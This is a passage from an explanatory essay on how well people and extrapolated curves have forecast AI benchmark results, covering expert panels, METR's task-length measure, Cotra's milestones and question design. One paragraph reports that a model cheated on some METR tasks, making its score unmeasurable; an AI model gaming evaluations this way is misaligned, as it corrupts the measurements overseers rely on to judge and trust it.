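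One study used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, to test a family of language models trained the same way with different amounts of computation. Without hints, the models scored near zero until training reached about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with more than 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%, so scores became measurable with about a thousandth of the computation.

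The researchers then fitted one S-curve to computing and hint size together. Leaving out its adjustable floor and ceiling, the formula is

score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the computing used in training and H is the size of the hint. The hinted scores show how steep the curve is, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, a version of the method predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23, which was 25.9%, to within 3 points. An ordinary curve was 13 points too low. Across three benchmarks and several model families, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

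Giving models hints might have improved forecasts for MATH in 2021, when every GPT-2 model scored below 7% and the benchmark's worked solutions could have supplied the hints. But the method forecasts how a larger model will score if trained the same way, so it could have given a better estimate for a bigger GPT-2 and would still have missed the techniques that produced Minerva's score.

### When a curve beats people

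In the forecasts for June 2023, linear extrapolation did well on MMLU but poorly on MATH. The MMLU record had been rising steadily through the middle of its range, and extending the line gave about 82%, which was about 9 points closer to the result than the Hypermind crowd's forecast and as good as Steinhardt's. On MATH, the only trend available was the jump to Minerva's score, and extending it missed by more than 15 points, while all three human forecasts were within 6. The human forecasters expected progress to slow after a jump, which linear extrapolation doesn't account for.

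Extrapolating a curve works better than human judgment when a score has been rising smoothly for a while and is well away from the top and bottom of its scale. People who ignore such a trend usually do worse, as some Cybench respondents did when they said only that the test was hard. The formulas that beat individual forecasters in the 2022 XPT are weaker evidence for extrapolation, since few of the tournament's questions were about AI scores.

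Benchmark scores don't stay in that middle range for long. The record score on OSWorld rose by 2.1 in log odds during the survey year. At that pace, a score takes about 16 months to climb from 20% to 80%, which leaves little time to collect data, fit a curve and forecast with it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

As scores approach the maximum, an extrapolated curve depends on a guess about what that maximum is. Pimpale and colleagues assumed 100% for SWE-bench Verified. Rescaling their 87% forecast to a maximum of 90%, in line with the higher estimates of faulty problems, would have given 78%, which was closer to the January result. But Mythos Preview passed 90% three months later, so that maximum would have been too low.

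Statistical extrapolation fails most seriously when developers change how they build models, because the change alters the relationship that the curve describes. People can respond to news of such a change. Survey respondents who answered after OpenAI announced o3 gave much higher forecasts for FrontierMath. Their forecasts were too high, but a curve fitted to the earlier record of 2% would have had almost no basis for a forecast.

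The pace of general progress can change too. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast its models' overall scores rose before and after a breakpoint. Scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the breakpoint, depending on which of three breakpoints it used. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to advances by its human researchers and doesn't know whether it will last. It also cautions that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

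In the illustration above, the log odds on SWE-bench Verified rise by 0.96 a year, which takes a score from 54% to 75% in the second year. If the pace doubles, the score reaches 89% instead. Forecasters have to judge whether to use the old pace or the new one, because the formula doesn't determine which is right.

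## Expert panels on coding and virology tests, 2025–2026

Most respondents to AI Digest's survey had volunteered, and few were senior. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has been surveying a panel made up mostly of prominent experts it invited. The project, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began its surveys in June 2025. The institute describes them as monthly, but the ninth closed on June 10, 2026, about a year after the first began, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

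### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as heavily cited researchers and contributors to leading AI models. Only about 7% of the people on its main lists took part. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the original invitations, and the overall results barely changed. But reweighting gives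 more influence to the lab staff who answered, so it can't show what those who declined would have forecast.

The panel avoids several weaknesses of earlier expert surveys. The institute ties panelists' rewards to proper scoring rules, writes out how each question will resolve, and shows past figures where they exist. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. On most numerical questions, panelists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The "median expert" figures below are the median of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts.

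### A coding test with 15 problems

LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from leading programming contests as they happen, so models are less likely to have memorized the solutions. Researchers from eight universities released it in June 2025 with 584 problems. The news site PPC Land reported that, without outside tools, the best models solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones.

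In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the record score on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on December 11, scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

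The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on problems the benchmark's organizers add later. The experts' median for 2026 was therefore at least 19 percentage points too low, or 1.1 in log odds. Their median for 2030 had also been reached about five years early.

A reader of the institute's post objected that the hard set held only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. When the survey opened, each of the top four models had solved one problem, or 6.7%. The median expert's forecast amounted to two solved problems by the end of 2026 and five by the end of 2030.

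GPT-5.2 was almost certainly a real improvement on the earlier leaders. A model with their 1-in-15 chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of the 15 only about once in 450 tries. GPT-5.2 had also probably passed the 14% success rate that matches the experts' forecast for 2026, since a model at that rate would solve five or more about once in 20 tries. How far above 14% it was is much less certain, because the 95% interval for five successes on 15 problems is about 15% to 58%.

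The reader also pointed out that the earlier four models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. A fivefold rise in one model's score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a fivefold rise in what AI can do. The panel was predicting the best score of a single model, so its forecast was still wrong.

The small number of problems should have raised the forecasts. A record is the best result among many models, and with so few problems the best result will often be a lucky one. If ten models each had an independent 14% chance of solving each problem, at least one would solve four or more (27%) about 80% of the time. Anyone who expected a typical leading model to score 14% should therefore have given a higher median for the record.

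Panelists disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%, or nine of 15 problems, by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which he reports was well above the average in every group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025. That would be eight of 15 problems, though it must come from a different problem set or a different system from the institute's 33%. If the 53% counts, the experts' error for 2026 grows to 1.9 in log odds, the same as the Hypermind crowd's on MATH in 2022.

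### Other forecasts already overtaken

Actual results have also reached several of the panel's other forecasts. The table shows the panel's published medians alongside the later figures Todd collected in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Date forecast for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts 75%, public 50% | End of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps to | Experts gave a 60% chance | By 2040 | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years |
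| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panelists 4% | End of 2025 | 5.7% |

The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and nine months later the record was 94%, 19 points above the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. Only 23% of the experts had forecast 90% or more by then. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page of that model's scores, lists a second version of the test's hardest tier, on which the best system now solves every problem. If Epoch AI revised the easier tiers too, the 40% and the 94% may not be strictly comparable. But corrections would have to account for 19 points to bring the record down to the median forecast.

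The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a large reward for a solution. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of contributing to a solution by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Even the second group looks optimistic compared with the wider profession. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem. Todd's own estimate of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 also looks far too low.

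A list of overtaken forecasts overstates the bias, as the Olympiad question did in the 2022 tournament, because any forecasts for 2030 that are too high cannot be proven wrong until then. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Still, the experts thought their median forecasts for 2030 were as likely to be too high as too low, and such forecasts should rarely be overtaken within 15 months.

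The work question had a fixed resolution date, and the error in its forecast may come from the starting figure. Murphy and colleagues explain that panelists saw a baseline of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implies about 4.1% for the same period. A forecast of 4% is double the old baseline, and the same doubling from 4.1% would have given about 8%, above the 5.7% that Todd reports. Forecasters may have estimated growth reasonably well, or even overestimated it, but started from the wrong figure, as with AI Digest's out-of-date Cybench and revenue figures.

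AI has also progressed quickly relative to the forecasts in later surveys. Experts surveyed in spring 2026 forecast the longest software task that AI would complete by the end of the year. AI nearly reached their median forecast before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The fifth survey, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. By July, the institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on that test, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

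Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute compares ever-newer AI systems with human forecasts from a single 2024 exercise, and accounts for the gap with a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable every month. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Matching an old human baseline also falls short of beating human forecasters, which is the event whose date the panel was asked to predict.

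### A virology test that AI had already matched

The institute found something similar in a separate 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which drew on 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They considered several abilities that language models might acquire, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

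The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the experts thought AI would probably be able to match a group of top virologists on a virology test between 2030 and 2040. Working with SecureBio, the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a 322-question test, also built with SecureBio, on which several models outscored most human specialists.

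The experts therefore predicted this result at least five years too late, since AI had reached it by 2025. Some may have answered before anyone tested o3, but that would explain months of the error at most. Superforecasters made a similar mistake in their first MATH forecasts in 2022, when many seem not to have known the current record. Here the experts knew how hard the questions were for a trained virologist, but human difficulty was a poor guide to AI's progress, as it had been on MATH. This evidence covers only one of the abilities in the study, and the forecast dates for the others may still prove about right.

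Forecasts of AI's practical effects may have erred in the other direction. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the outcome. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results, which suggests that AI had helped less than they expected. The trial was not a benchmark, but the two virology results together fit the pattern Ajeya Cotra called conventional wisdom, in which people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

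### Credentialed experts and AI enthusiasts

AI Digest's survey resolved on December 31, 2025, eleven days after the panel's coding question closed. Its respondents had far fewer credentials than the panelists, yet their median forecast for FrontierMath was within one percentage point of the actual score.

Timing explains part of the difference. When that survey opened, FrontierMath was near the bottom of its S-curve, like the hard coding problems at 6.7%. Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 missed the result by 1.7 in log odds, more than the panel's minimum error of 1.1 on the coding test. Those who answered later could see that scores had started to climb steeply. The panelists had no similar warning about the coding test, because GPT-5.2's score came after their survey closed. Enthusiasts therefore did no better than experts when they forecast before a breakthrough on a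 test where scores were close to zero.

The panel made its FrontierMath forecasts in the summer of 2025, when o3 was already public, so their date doesn't excuse them. OpenAI had reported a score of about 24% for o3. Rising from there to the panel's forecast of 75% at the end of 2030 means gaining about 2.3 in log odds over five and a half years, or 0.4 a year. The OSWorld record rose by 2.1 in log odds in 2025 alone.

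Todd's own forecasts allow a rougher comparison between the two groups. In August 2025 he expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he describes himself as more bullish than most of the panel. AI Digest's respondents, most of whom had answered seven or eight months before him, gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also thought in percentage points, so after a rise from 2% to 4% he would expect a rise from 10% to 12%, when a steady exponential would go from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterward. He is one panelist, and he calls his formal forecasts rushed, but both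 habits would make any forecaster too cautious about a low score.

The evidence suggests that a lack of AI specialists does not explain the panel's errors, although more than half of its experts are economists or policy specialists. Across the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four professions, and few were statistically significant. Computer scientists and industry staff made much the same forecasts as economists.

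Following new results closely may matter more than professional standing. People who answered AI Digest's survey had chosen one mainly about AI scores, while the panelists had agreed to forecast AI's effects on many subjects, from electricity use to hiring. The panelists' fourth survey asked the coding question alongside others on company valuations and data centers. This explanation fits the virology result, but it remains a guess because nobody appears to have asked both groups the same questions on the same date.

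The enthusiasts also tended to expect fast progress, and some overestimated it. Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their results from the 2025 survey did worst on tests where they had forecast too much progress, one on SWE-bench Verified and two on RE-Bench. Two of the group's members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. By July 2026 their estimate had risen to about 75%.

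## Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete, 2025–2026

Forecasting what AI will score on today's benchmarks in 2030 isn't useful, because the best systems will probably have reached the maximum score years earlier. The commentary *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that tests hard enough for the AI systems of 2027 or 2035 don't exist yet. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the research group METR, proposes getting around this by measuring the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, in hours of human work.

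### How METR measures task length

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. AI agents then attempt every task six times. For each agent, METR fits an S-curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length:

log odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

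t is the time a human takes to do the task, a sets the agent's general level, and b is how much the log odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log odds are zero, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which they are ln 4, about 1.39.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, or 2.45 doublings, so b, the drop in the log-odds of success per doubling of task length, is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57. At that rate, GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

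The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Nor does an agent have an even chance on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

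Forecasters like the measure for two reasons. A horizon in hours has no 100% ceiling, so the same chart can show GPT-2 and a model released six years later. The horizon has also grown steadily, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR found that an exponential curve fitted this growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A forecaster needs only the current horizon and a doubling time to extrapolate the trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

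### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Two doublings would bring it to 19.3 hours. At METR's long-run estimate of one doubling every 196 days, it would double 1.86 times in a year and reach 17.5 hours (4.82 × 2^1.86).

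Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of about 40. Over 12 months, the median implies a doubling time of about 5.2 months, the 20th percentile about 7.3 and the 80th about 3.9.

Forecasts depend heavily on which past models the trend includes. On January 29, two weeks after her forecast, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which gives doubling times for several periods on both its old set of tasks and a new, larger one. The table extends each trend for a year from Opus 4.5's horizon.

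| Models used for the trend | Old tasks, from 4 h 49 min | New tasks, from 5 h 20 min |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 17.5 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 22 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 49 hours | 93 hours |

Cotra could not have used the new tasks, but METR had already released the old scores for each model. Extending the trend since 2024 in those scores gave 49 hours, above her 80th percentile. She had only a few recent models to go on in judging whether the faster pace would last, and her median leaned toward the long-run trend. Benjamin Todd blamed the same habit for his own low forecasts.

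In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its low end was no higher than the new estimate for Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave little weight to the exact figure and relied more on the 19 longest tasks, which METR thought would take a person over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser, which would take a person weeks or months.

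She wrote this on March 5, seven weeks after her forecast, and concluded that by December agents would succeed more than half the time on 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was that they would succeed half the time on tasks of over 100 hours. If her January forecast was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 100 hours was at about its 99th percentile.

Cotra, who by then worked at METR, also doubted that the measure would remain meaningful for tasks that long. Unlike an hour of debugging, a month-long project can be usefully split among several workers with a written plan. If most long projects can be broken into shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, and its time horizon, measured in hours of work by one person, would rise sharply. She thought this would probably not fully work, because planning the split is itself a long task. A colleague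 had suggested measuring the calendar time a large team needs instead.

Her January forecasts of other quantities also followed recent trends. She expected a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the December record of 154 plus another year of growth at 15.5 points per year. Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion (Planned Obsolescence).

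### The expert panel's forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a similar question about the 80% horizon between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The record had doubled in under three weeks, but much of that apparent speed came from delays in measurement. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and often takes longer. Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's coding scores in April, so panelists could have known that a stronger model had yet to be measured.

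The experts' median forecast amounts to 1.18 doublings in the 255 days left in the year, or one every 216 days. That is slightly slower than the seven-month trend, which would have given 3.7 hours. METR's estimate for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, would have given 5.8 hours.

The panel also forecast when an AI would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their forecast of 3.4 hours. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.23 doublings, which at the seven-month pace would happen by the autumn of 2027. For the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, growth would have to slow to one doubling every 29 months or more, starting in January 2027. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown, but people may also forecast slower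 progress when asked for a date than when asked for a value.

In METR's March 2026 note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a researcher thought the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. A 20% increase would raise Mythos Preview's 80% horizon to about 3 hours 43 minutes, above the experts' forecast for December.

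### How the measure ran out

A time horizon has no upper limit in theory, but METR can only measure a long one with tasks that are long enough. Its January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had times from people who had done them, and the rest were estimates. On May 8, along with the Mythos Preview result, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

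Because there are so few long tasks, small changes to the task set affect the estimates. The new task set raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although nearly the same models were measured.

In June METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A contest question about the model's horizon would have had three defensible answers, the largest about 24 times the smallest.

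Two reanalyses published this autumn looked for deeper problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a true horizon of 24 hours could be measured as 10 or 55, both outside Cotra's range. Forecasting questions about the growth rate would therefore be less vulnerable to such errors than questions about the horizon's length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its stronger workers to the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

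*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, which may have made growth in those years look faster than it was. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so this effect can't explain the fast growth since.

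### METR's November figures

On November 20, 2026, METR replaced its measurements with an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new set includes much longer tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

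If a working week is 40 hours and the figure is a 50% horizon, the record is near Cotra's 80th percentile from January and well above her median. It is also less than half of her revised guess from March, so she may have overcorrected. The comparison is rough because she was forecasting for tasks like METR's old ones, and the year has several weeks left.

The panel's forecast has probably been less accurate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at about 7 hours. That is twice the panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 and close to the eight hours it expected in 2030.

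Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, had calculated this pace and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a large share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November. The old scores since 2024 gave nearly the same doubling time, 109 days, so in this case the simplest extrapolation of recent data was more accurate than forecasts of a slowdown.

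For the update, METR also tested models on work that a computer can't grade. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train models intensively on code and mathematics because a program can check the answers, so the horizon may be a poor guide to progress on work that a program can't check.

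### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters overestimated progress in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of 8 hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes (Greenblatt 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). He estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days.

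The scenario *AI 2027* included a chart in which growth kept speeding up. In the discussion under tdo's post, one reader took the chart to show an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, but the record was still 1.5 hours the following April. Another reader noted that the scenario predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Models didn't pass 85% until the spring of 2026.

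Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade of 65% for the scenario's pace is an average of such measures and covers only events up to the end of 2025. One of the weakest results was for uplift, the speedup that AI gives to researchers. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down, so they started from too high a figure. They estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about what they had thought it was in early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh, because uplift had grown a good deal during the year.

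The grading post also extrapolated the scenario's pace of progress to the end of 2026. One version of the team's model gave an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, and another gave about a year. The two results differ roughly 17-fold, although both versions were meant to represent the same pace of progress. Both are far longer than the roughly 7 hours estimated above.

### Cotra's ten milestones

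Cotra also made ten forecasts in January that did not depend on METR's tasks. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed the forecasts on August 13 with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Area | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
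|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
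| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete five of the ten milestones by the end of the year. At an even pace, it would have completed about three by mid-August, but a generous count of the table gives four. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video about on schedule.

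The count depends on lenient decisions. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain the work well enough to write the papers themselves. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Planning a wedding is harder to specify, and she thought agents' poor reliability and judgment would hold them back.

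### From task length to research speed

In mid-2026 the AI 2027 team stopped relying only on time horizons to predict when AI would replace programmers. Its milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply growth in horizons will speed up, and their assumptions about this can move the predicted date by years.

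The team now gives most weight to uplift. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra output from AI, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra output doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean about a 20-fold speedup. The extra output would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

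The end point matters less in this method than it does with time horizons. Raising the required speedup from 20-fold to 32-fold adds less than four months. But the starting point matters a lot, because estimates of current uplift range from METR's lowest results to the fourfold average in Anthropic's staff survey. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13 months.

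On November 5, METR published a more direct measurement, an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR found that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

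The figure is harder to check than a benchmark score. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of it had several plausible interpretations (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The published case relies largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a statistical estimate built from many benchmark scores.

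## How question wording and timing change the measured error

The Hypermind crowd's first MATH forecast, 12.7%, was 37.6 points too low because Google announced Minerva's 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence. The best published score on June 29 was still 6.9%, so if the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been 5.8 points too high.

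The record on June 29 also depended on which test results had been published. OpenAI's davinci-002 was already available and could solve 19.1% of the problems, but that score first appeared in the Minerva paper. If someone had published it a week earlier, the forecast would have been 6.4 points too low.

### Jumps and single dates

Suppose a forecaster knows that a record will jump from 7% to 50% at some point in the next two years, with every day equally likely. Her best forecast for one year from now gives each score half the probability. If organizers grade only her median, she is equally likely to be exactly right or 43 points off.

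Asking for several dates reduces this noise. Across Hypermind's four MATH dates, the crowd's average error was about +47 points. If the first date had been one day earlier, the average would still have been about +36. The four dates aren't independent tests, though, because Minerva's early jump raised the record on all the later dates.

Organizers can also ask when a score will be reached. Because a record can't fall, the record on a given date is at least s if and only if s has been reached by that date. The same beliefs therefore answer both questions, and a crowd's median date for reaching a score is the date on which its median forecast reaches that score. Interpolating in log odds between the Hypermind medians for 2024 and 2025 gives a median date of about the end of May 2025 for reaching 50.3%. By this measure, the crowd was about 35 months too late, and moving Google's announcement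 by a day would change the error by a day.

When a question fixes the score but not the date, slow cases stay open and drop out of early grading, as happened with the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament. Organizers can avoid this by fixing both, but then the answer can depend on a single day. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% chance that a system would pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. With a deadline of March 31, the same question would have resolved "no".

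A question's opening and closing dates also affect the measured error. The Metaculus question on MATH scores opened on July 4, 2022, four days after Minerva was announced, so its users did not have to predict the jump that threw off Hypermind's first forecasts. In the earlier Metaculus tournament, a record was broken a few days before one question closed to forecasts. The platform's weighted forecast then clustered tightly around the new figure, although the question would not resolve for another nine months.

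Asking about a trend also reduces the noise. Manifold's copy of the 2026 survey question on METR's time horizons asks for a doubling time, calculated by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the record-setting horizons of the previous 12 months. A trader there argued that this protects against a lucky final measurement, and it partly does. With seven evenly spaced records, an error in the last one changes the fitted slope about a third less than it changes a slope drawn from the first record to the last.

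### Calculators, repeated attempts and cost

In August 2023, six weeks after that year's MATH question resolved at 69.6%, a paper reported that GPT-4 had solved 84.3% of the problems using a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs. A reader of Steinhardt's review asked whether such a result would count for the later dates, since the Metaculus question's text didn't rule it out.

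One of MATH's creators replied that the rule against calculators dated from the beginning of 2022. The rule was in a comment under a different question, which Barnett had opened in December 2021, and the creator conceded that Steinhardt's question might not include it. Someone could have read all of Steinhardt's question carefully and still forecast the wrong quantity. The record score with calculators allowed differed from the record without them by 0.85 in log odds, about five times Steinhardt's error for June 2023.

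MATH's creator had sound reasons for the rule against calculators. The problems come from competitions that ban them, and the people whose scores the team had collected worked without them. Many of the harder problems become much easier with a program that tries a thousand possible answers and keeps the one that works, so a high score would show only that the model can write a short script. The creator was happy to allow calculators on MMLU because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

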